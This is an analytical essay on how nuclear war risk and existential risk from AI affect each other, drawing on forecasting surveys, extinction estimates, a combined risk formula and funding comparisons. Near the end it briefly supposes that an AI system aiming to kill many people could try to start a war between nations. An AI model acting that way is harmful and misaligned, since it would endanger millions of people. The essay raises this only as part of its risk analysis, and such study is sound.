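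New human data would be the hardest to replace. Developers now use conversations with users, corrections from paid experts and fresh writing from the web, and a war would reduce all of these. Developers could get around part of the shortage with reinforcement learning, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as a second stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. This stage needs computing power more than new human writing, because software can check many of the answers in mathematics and programming.

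Developers could also train models on text that other models had written. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues did this over several generations and found that the models gradually lost rare words and unusual facts, then produced nonsense. Later experiments by other researchers largely avoided the problem by keeping the original human text in the training data, so a pre-war archive would stay valuable for a long time. But the archive would not cover anything that had changed since, so a model trained only on pre-war text could send a relief convoy over bridges that the war had destroyed.

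## How the links change the value of work on existential risks

People who donate or work to reduce existential risk have to divide their effort between preventing nuclear war and making AI safe. Each danger affects the other, so the value of either kind of work depends partly on how it affects the other danger. How much this matters depends on a few probabilities that nobody can measure.

### How likely a nuclear catastrophe is

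Williams, Karger and colleagues ran the largest survey on the question, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). They asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The respondents included 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people who had beaten experts and intelligence analysts in earlier prediction contests. The median answer was 5 per cent among the specialists, 1 per cent among the superforecasters and 10 per cent in a sample of the American public. The specialists disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

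It is hard to say which group to believe. Superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on questions that resolved within six months. The specialists know more about the weapons, but earlier specialists may have been too pessimistic. In a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar, the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years, and none happened. This counts against them only slightly, because an event with a 20 per cent chance fails to happen four times out of five. Williams and colleagues collected both groups' forecasts in 2024, before the war with Iran and the current AI models.

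Spread evenly over 21 years, 5 per cent is about 0.24 per cent a year and 1 per cent is about 0.05 per cent a year.

The median specialist thought a nuclear detonation before 2030 by a state that wrongly believed it was under attack (1.3 per cent) about as likely as a deliberate one (1 per cent). The superforecasters thought the mistaken kind only a fifth as likely as the deliberate kind (0.1 against 0.5 per cent). A false alarm from a missile classifier would lead to the mistaken kind, so the superforecasters have much less reason to worry about AI in warning systems. The median participant would not have changed their forecast on learning that missile submarines would become easier to detect by 2030, which counts against the view that AI will start wars by making submarines easier to find.

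Even if policymakers agreed on the probability of disaster, they could still disagree about what to do. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes a description of the Cuban Missile Crisis in which the hawks backed whatever seemed most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves tried above all to make disaster less likely. A hawk and a dove could both put the risk at 1 per cent and still recommend opposite policies.

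### How much of the risk comes from AI

Williams and colleagues asked specialists and superforecasters about a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly develop a way to assess AI in nuclear command systems and suspend the use of high-risk models there. The median specialist thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. The researchers did not ask what share of that risk comes from AI, and this was their closest question.

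AI's share could be larger than that, because the policy would leave lower-risk models in place and would not bind India, Pakistan or North Korea. It could also be smaller, because cooperation between rivals might reduce the risk for reasons unrelated to AI.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has made a much higher guess, that AI-linked risks might account for most of the risk of nuclear war over the next 30 years. He calls this a weak guess without much basis. His guess covers every way AI might affect the chance of war, including an arms race, a preventive strike and better tracking of hidden weapons, while the survey question covered only software in the command system, so the two don't contradict each other.

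The ratings in Aird and Aldred's *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons* follow the same pattern. They gave "medium" importance to AI in nuclear command and to autonomous weapons, but "medium/high" to advances in AI generally and to better detection of launchers. They wrote most of this in 2022, call the ratings very quick and rough, and did not set out to cover the ways these technologies might lower the risk.

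AI might also make nuclear war more likely by way of smaller wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model how a civil war or regional war could become a war between great powers:

P = (rate of smaller wars) × (share that draw in great powers on opposing sides) × (share of those that create pressure to escalate) × (1 − share of those that the powers manage to calm down)

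When rival powers nearly always manage to de-escalate, even a small drop in their success rate can multiply the risk of war. There were 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in twenty of these conflicts draws in rival great powers, that one in twenty of those creates serious pressure to escalate, and that the powers de-escalate 98 per cent of the time. The yearly chance of a great-power war from this source is then about 0.3 per cent. If AI reduced the success rate from 98 to 96 per cent, that chance would double.

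Kempkey and colleagues think something like this could happen because AI shortens the time leaders have to decide and fills the information they rely on with fakes, although better crisis-management software could make it less likely. No proxy war of the Cold War turned into a great-power war, which they attribute to constant and sometimes barely successful management rather than low risk. But they judge only the direction of each change, not its size, and do not estimate the risk of great-power war. So nobody has a real estimate of AI's share, which could be anywhere from a twentieth to well over half.

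### Whether a war would kill everyone

Estimates of the chance that a nuclear war would end in extinction differ more than estimates of the chance of war. In a 2022 forecasting tournament summarised by Williams and colleagues, the median nuclear specialist gave an 8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4 per cent. Their median estimates for extinction from nuclear war were 0.55 and 0.074 per cent. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its estimate for a war on that scale suggests that, if such a war happened, the specialists would put the chance of extinction at about 7 per cent and the superforecasters at about 2 per cent. These figures are rough, because dividing one median by another doesn't necessarily give the median forecaster's view.

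Grilo's very different figure of six in a trillion a year is the geometric mean of two estimates. The first, about 5.5 in ten billion, is the product of three numbers: a 1.3 per cent yearly chance of a nuclear attack, a 4.2 per cent chance that the war would leave humanity unable to grow enough food, and a one in a million chance that such a shortage would kill everyone. The second, which Grilo derived from the death tolls of past wars, is almost nine thousand times lower.

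The one-in-a-million figure is the weak point of Grilo's estimate. It is roughly the yearly chance that an ordinary mammal species dies out, because such species tend to last about a million years. A critic on the forum where Grilo published the estimate objected that this figure describes a species in normal conditions, not a starving one. Grilo answered that humans short of food would be in about the same position as a random mammal species, which has no farms to rely on.

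Using a geometric average also lowers the result. Someone who thought Grilo's two estimates equally likely to be right would use the ordinary average, which is 47 times higher. Another critic made a more damaging version of this point. If there is even a one in ten chance that the true risk is 0.001 per cent a year, the best estimate must be at least one in a million a year, even if the risk is otherwise zero. That is about 170,000 times Grilo's figure, though still very small.

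All these estimates assume something like today's arsenals. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, accepted that current weapons were very unlikely to kill everyone directly, but noted that the world once had more than 70,000 warheads and could now afford far more. His calculations, quoted in *Appendix*, assume that the United States returned to its Cold War level of military spending, which would now be about $2.1 trillion a year. Half of that would buy 10,000 to 20,000 intercontinental missiles a year, at $50 million to $100 million each. With several warheads per missile, the United States and China could build up to millions of warheads in a decade or so. Shulman added that if AI and robots greatly sped up economic growth, the numbers could be orders of magnitude larger.

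AI could make nuclear war worse without making it more likely. A country that believed its rival's AI could find and intercept most of its missiles would have a reason to build a great many warheads, and AI would have made them cheap. Without such a reason, it isn't obvious why any government would want a million warheads, since a few hundred are enough to deter. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected about 13,500 in the world by 2040, hardly more than there were then.

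### An early calculation on LessWrong

The first attempt to combine both dangers in one calculation seems to be an old exchange between two LessWrong users. One had guessed that preventing nuclear war would lower existential risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. The other broke this guess into three factors: the chance of a nuclear war, the chance that superhuman AI would turn out well without a war, and the chance that a war would prevent this good outcome if it would otherwise have happened.

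If the chance of war is one in five and the chance of a good outcome otherwise is one in four, the first and last factors multiply to one in twenty. For the total to be 0.1 to 1 percentage points, the middle factor must be between 2 and 20 per cent. The second user thought the lower end was plausible, and perhaps even the upper end.

The same user then noticed that the middle factor could be negative, because a war might prevent a bad outcome. The reply was that this needn't matter much. If preventing war is twice as likely to reduce existential risk as to raise it by the same amount, the expected benefit is two-thirds minus one-third, or a third of what it would be if preventing war were certain to reduce the risk. This is correct only for someone who already has reason to think the odds are two to one.

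The exchange also raised the possibility that a particular measure might not be good even if preventing nuclear war is good on average, because each measure prevents particular kinds of war. A better hotline between India and Pakistan would prevent wars that do not hit the AI companies, while a better early-warning satellite over the Pacific would prevent wars that destroy them.

### One formula for both directions

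Four numbers are enough to bring the arguments together. Let *w* be the chance of a nuclear war before advanced AI arrives, and *n* the chance that such a war causes an existential catastrophe directly. Let *a*₀ be the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if there is no war, and *a*₁ the chance after a war that did not end everything. The total risk is then

R = w[n + (1 − n)a₁] + (1 − w)a₀

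and going from no chance of war to certain war changes it by

n + (1 − n)a₁ − a₀

This formula leaves out the deaths and suffering of the war itself, which are reason enough to prevent it, so a negative result would not be an argument for letting a war happen.

This example uses 1 per cent for *n* and 10 per cent for *a*₀, which is Ord's figure for AI. If people would build AI more recklessly after a war and *a*₁ were 15 per cent, a war would add 5.9 percentage points to existential risk. If a war gave people time to learn and *a*₁ were 5 per cent, it would subtract 4.1 points. The net effect is zero when *a*₁ is about 9.1 per cent, so a war would have to cut the risk from AI by about a tenth to offset its own direct risk. For someone who thought 15 and 5 per cent equally likely, the expected increase would be 0.9 points, nearly all of it from *n*.

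These effects assume that war is certain. With *w* at the specialists' 5 per cent, total risk is 10.3 per cent in the pessimistic case and 9.8 per cent in the optimistic one, so the disagreement about what a nuclear war would do to AI changes the total by half a percentage point. In the pessimistic case, eliminating the risk of war would reduce total risk by about 0.3 points, as would lowering *a*₀ from 10 to 9.7 per cent. At the superforecasters' 1 per cent, the effects of war on total risk are a fifth as large.

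The formula could easily mislead because the 5 per cent covers very different wars. Specialists divide the risk fairly evenly among five regional rivalries, and an Indian–Pakistani war that killed 10 million people would count towards *w* but might have little effect on AI. If half the wars leave *a*₁ at 10 per cent and half raise it to 15, a war that was certain to happen would add 3.4 percentage points rather than 5.9.

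The other mistake is to treat everything that accompanies a war as an effect of the war. Frightened, hostile governments are more likely to fight and also more likely to build AI carelessly. If AI went badly more often in possible futures with a nuclear war, part of the difference would come from this hostility, which would still be there if the war had been averted. Only the part that the war itself causes belongs in *a*₁.

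Small wars may deserve more attention than existential-risk researchers usually give them. *Appendix* notes that these researchers tend to assume the largest wars matter most, but that people's reactions to a smaller exchange might do serious harm, which could matter even if it were not very likely. Suppose a limited exchange has a 4 per cent chance of happening, would not itself cause extinction, and would raise AI risk by 2 points. It adds 0.08 points to expected AI risk, while a great-power war with a 1 per cent chance of happening and the full 5.9-point effect adds 0.06.

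AI also raises *w*. If Cotton-Barratt is right and AI accounts for, say, half of the specialists' 5 per cent, AI's effect on nuclear war adds about 0.15 points to existential risk in the pessimistic case, much less than the 10 per cent that AI contributes directly. But a 2.5 per cent chance of at least 10 million deaths means at least 250,000 expected deaths, so the main reason to keep dangerous AI out of nuclear command is to protect people alive now.

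### What war risk does to AI safety work

A nuclear war would also destroy some of the value of current AI safety work. If the chance of war is 5 per cent and 30 per cent of that value would survive, the expected loss is 5 per cent of 70 per cent, or 3.5 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of war it is 0.7 per cent, and even with a 20 per cent chance it is only 14 per cent. A safety researcher choosing what to work on can therefore mostly ignore nuclear war.

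The surviving share would vary a lot between projects. Much of the value of published methods and open software would survive, for the same reason that text and open-weight models would. Little would survive from a safety team inside one company or a law whose regulator no longer existed. Agreements between the United States and China would presumably be worth nothing after a war between them, though an agreement that helped to prevent such a war would already have been valuable.

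Protecting work on existential risks against nuclear war has limited value. Raising the share of the work that would survive from 30 to 60 per cent recovers 1.5 per cent of its value, so it makes sense to spend about 1.5 per cent of a budget on protection, and not much more. Copying results to several continents costs far less than that, but moving whole teams to New Zealand costs far more.

These figures may understate the value of improving survival. If few safety researchers survived and AI became more dangerous, each surviving result might be worth more than before the war. If it were worth twice as much, the expected loss would fall from 3.5 to 2 per cent, and the same 30-point improvement in survival would be worth 3 per cent of the total instead of 1.5.

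### Delay and years of exposure

Many proposals for AI safety involve developing AI more slowly. Macias objects that every year of delay is another year in which a nuclear war could happen. At the specialists' estimate of 0.24 per cent a year, delaying advanced AI by ten years adds about 2.4 percentage points to *w*. In the pessimistic case, that adds 0.14 points of existential risk, so the delay lowers existential risk overall if ten more years of safety research reduce *a*₀ from 10 per cent to below about 9.85. In the optimistic case, the extra exposure to nuclear war does not count against delay, at least in this formula.

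The deaths matter more. An extra 2.4 per cent chance of losing at least 10 million people amounts to at least 240,000 expected deaths. But delaying advanced AI would add those expected deaths only if its arrival would end the danger of nuclear war. If AI left that danger unchanged, the world would face the same risk over those ten years with or without it.

AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war. Suppose advanced AI would either cut the yearly risk to a tenth or multiply it by ten, the two ends of the range that *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers. Today's yearly risk of 0.24 per cent comes to 2.4 per cent over a decade. A tenth of that yearly rate would come to 0.24 per cent over the decade, and ten times the rate to about 22 per cent. Delaying AI by a decade would therefore add about 2 percentage points of nuclear risk if AI would have been protective, and avoid about 19 if it would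 have been dangerous. On these numbers, nuclear risk is a reason to hurry AI only for someone at least about 90 per cent sure that AI would reduce it.

None of this applies to a delay caused by a nuclear war. Survivors who had to wait forty years for new chip factories would spend those years with whatever weapons were left, and possibly with an enemy who had already used such weapons.

### Where the next dollar should go

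Grilo concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should fund work on AI rather than nuclear war. His estimate of extinction risk from AI, 0.001 per cent a year, is far below Ord's but still 1.7 million times his own estimate for nuclear war. He estimates that the world spent about 35 times as much on nuclear risk ($4 billion in 2020) as on AI safety ($114 million in 2023). He multiplies the two ratios and gets about 60 million times as much extinction risk per dollar of spending for AI as for nuclear war. He does not believe that the best AI grants are close to 60 million times better, and he expects AI safety to become much less neglected.

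Including the effect of nuclear war on AI risk removes most of that ratio. If a nuclear war has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would make an AI catastrophe 50 per cent more likely, then abolishing nuclear war would do 2.5 per cent as much good as abolishing AI risk (5 per cent of 50 per cent), leaving aside extinction caused directly by war. The ratio is 40 to 1 with either Ord's or Grilo's estimate of AI risk, and about 1,400 to 1 per dollar with Grilo's spending figures. AI still comes out far ahead, but the result now depends on numbers that a better argument could change.

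Shulman put this objection to Grilo, arguing that a war that wrecked the NATO economies and their chip supply, and left China dominant just as AGI was arriving, would greatly change the chance of permanent totalitarian rule. Grilo replied that he would not be surprised if the chance that a nuclear war would result in AI locking in such a regime this century was below one in 100 million. If the chance of war is 5 per cent and war would raise the chance of lock-in by one percentage point, the figure is one in 2,000. The size of this disagreement shows that neither of them has much evidence.

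They hardly differ on funding, though. Shulman also thought that extra donations did more good elsewhere, that really good opportunities to prevent nuclear war were scarce, and that people should judge nuclear projects mostly by the ordinary measure of lives saved.

The survey makes it possible to try that. Williams and colleagues asked how much each of several policies would lower the risk of catastrophe, and how much likelier governments would be to adopt it if a non-profit had $500 million to spend on persuading them. Here are the three policies that specialists thought most effective, with the specialists' medians first and the superforecasters' second:

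| Policy | Fall in risk if adopted (points) | Extra chance of adoption with $500 million (points) | Expected fall in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear states | 0.85 / 0.10 | 10 / 8 | 0.085 / 0.008 |
| Fail-safe reviews in all nuclear states | 0.50 / 0.10 | 15 / 3 | 0.075 / 0.003 |
| Joint AI risk assessment and moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command | 0.50 / 0.04 | 10 / 3 | 0.050 / 0.001 |

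The last column multiplies medians from different questions, so its figures are only rough estimates. If a catastrophe killed exactly 10 million people, the crisis network would save 8,500 expected lives on the specialists' figures, at about $59,000 each, and 800 on the superforecasters', at about $625,000 each. Either cost would be worth paying for the American government, whose transport department values a prevented death at more than $13 million. The best global-health charities save a life for much less, roughly $5,000. But 10 million is the minimum death toll, and if a typical catastrophe killed 200 million, the cost per life on the specialists' figures would drop to about $3,000.

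The AI moratorium ranks last of the three for both groups. The specialists expected as much from it as from fail-safe reviews but thought money would do less to get it adopted, while the superforecasters expected less from the policy itself. It also does the least for AI safety in general, because keeping a model out of missile warning systems doesn't prevent it from failing in other uses.

*Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a later version of the same research, adds that respondents saw less value in two much more widely discussed reforms: a promise never to use nuclear weapons first and an end to the American president's sole authority to launch them.

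### Work that helps with both dangers

Governments could use a crisis network to explain AI incidents as well as missile incidents. A reliable way to inspect what a rival's data centres are training would help to enforce limits on dangerous AI and reduce the fear that could lead to a preventive war.

Security work that keeps intruders out of nuclear command lowers *w* and may also lower *a*₀. Part of *a*₀ may come from nuclear weapons, since an AI system that aimed to kill a great many people could try to start a war between countries.

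Kempkey and colleagues suggest looking for such overlaps systematically. Five factors recur in the routes they describe from small wars to disaster: poor information, shorter decision times, great powers' fear of each other, the spread of AI capabilities and the erosion of norms. Addressing any of them would help on several routes at once. However, they warn that a factor which appears on several routes is also easy to count several times.

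Some safety work could reduce one risk while raising another, and controls on chip exports are the clearest case. They might slow a dangerous rival or allow more time for research, but they might also make an invasion of Taiwan more likely by persuading China that it is permanently falling behind while the factories it needs are in Taiwan. Among the specialists whom Williams and colleagues surveyed, the median chance of a Chinese invasion before 2030 was 25 per cent, and an invasion would raise the median forecast of nuclear catastrophe about 2.3-fold, from 5 to roughly 11.5 per cent. For the average to stay at 5 per cent, the figure without an invasion has to be about 2.8 per cent. If the invasion itself causes that difference, a policy that makes an invasion one percentage point more likely adds about 0.09 points to the risk of nuclear catastrophe, which would cancel the entire reduction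 the specialists expected from spending $500 million on a crisis network.
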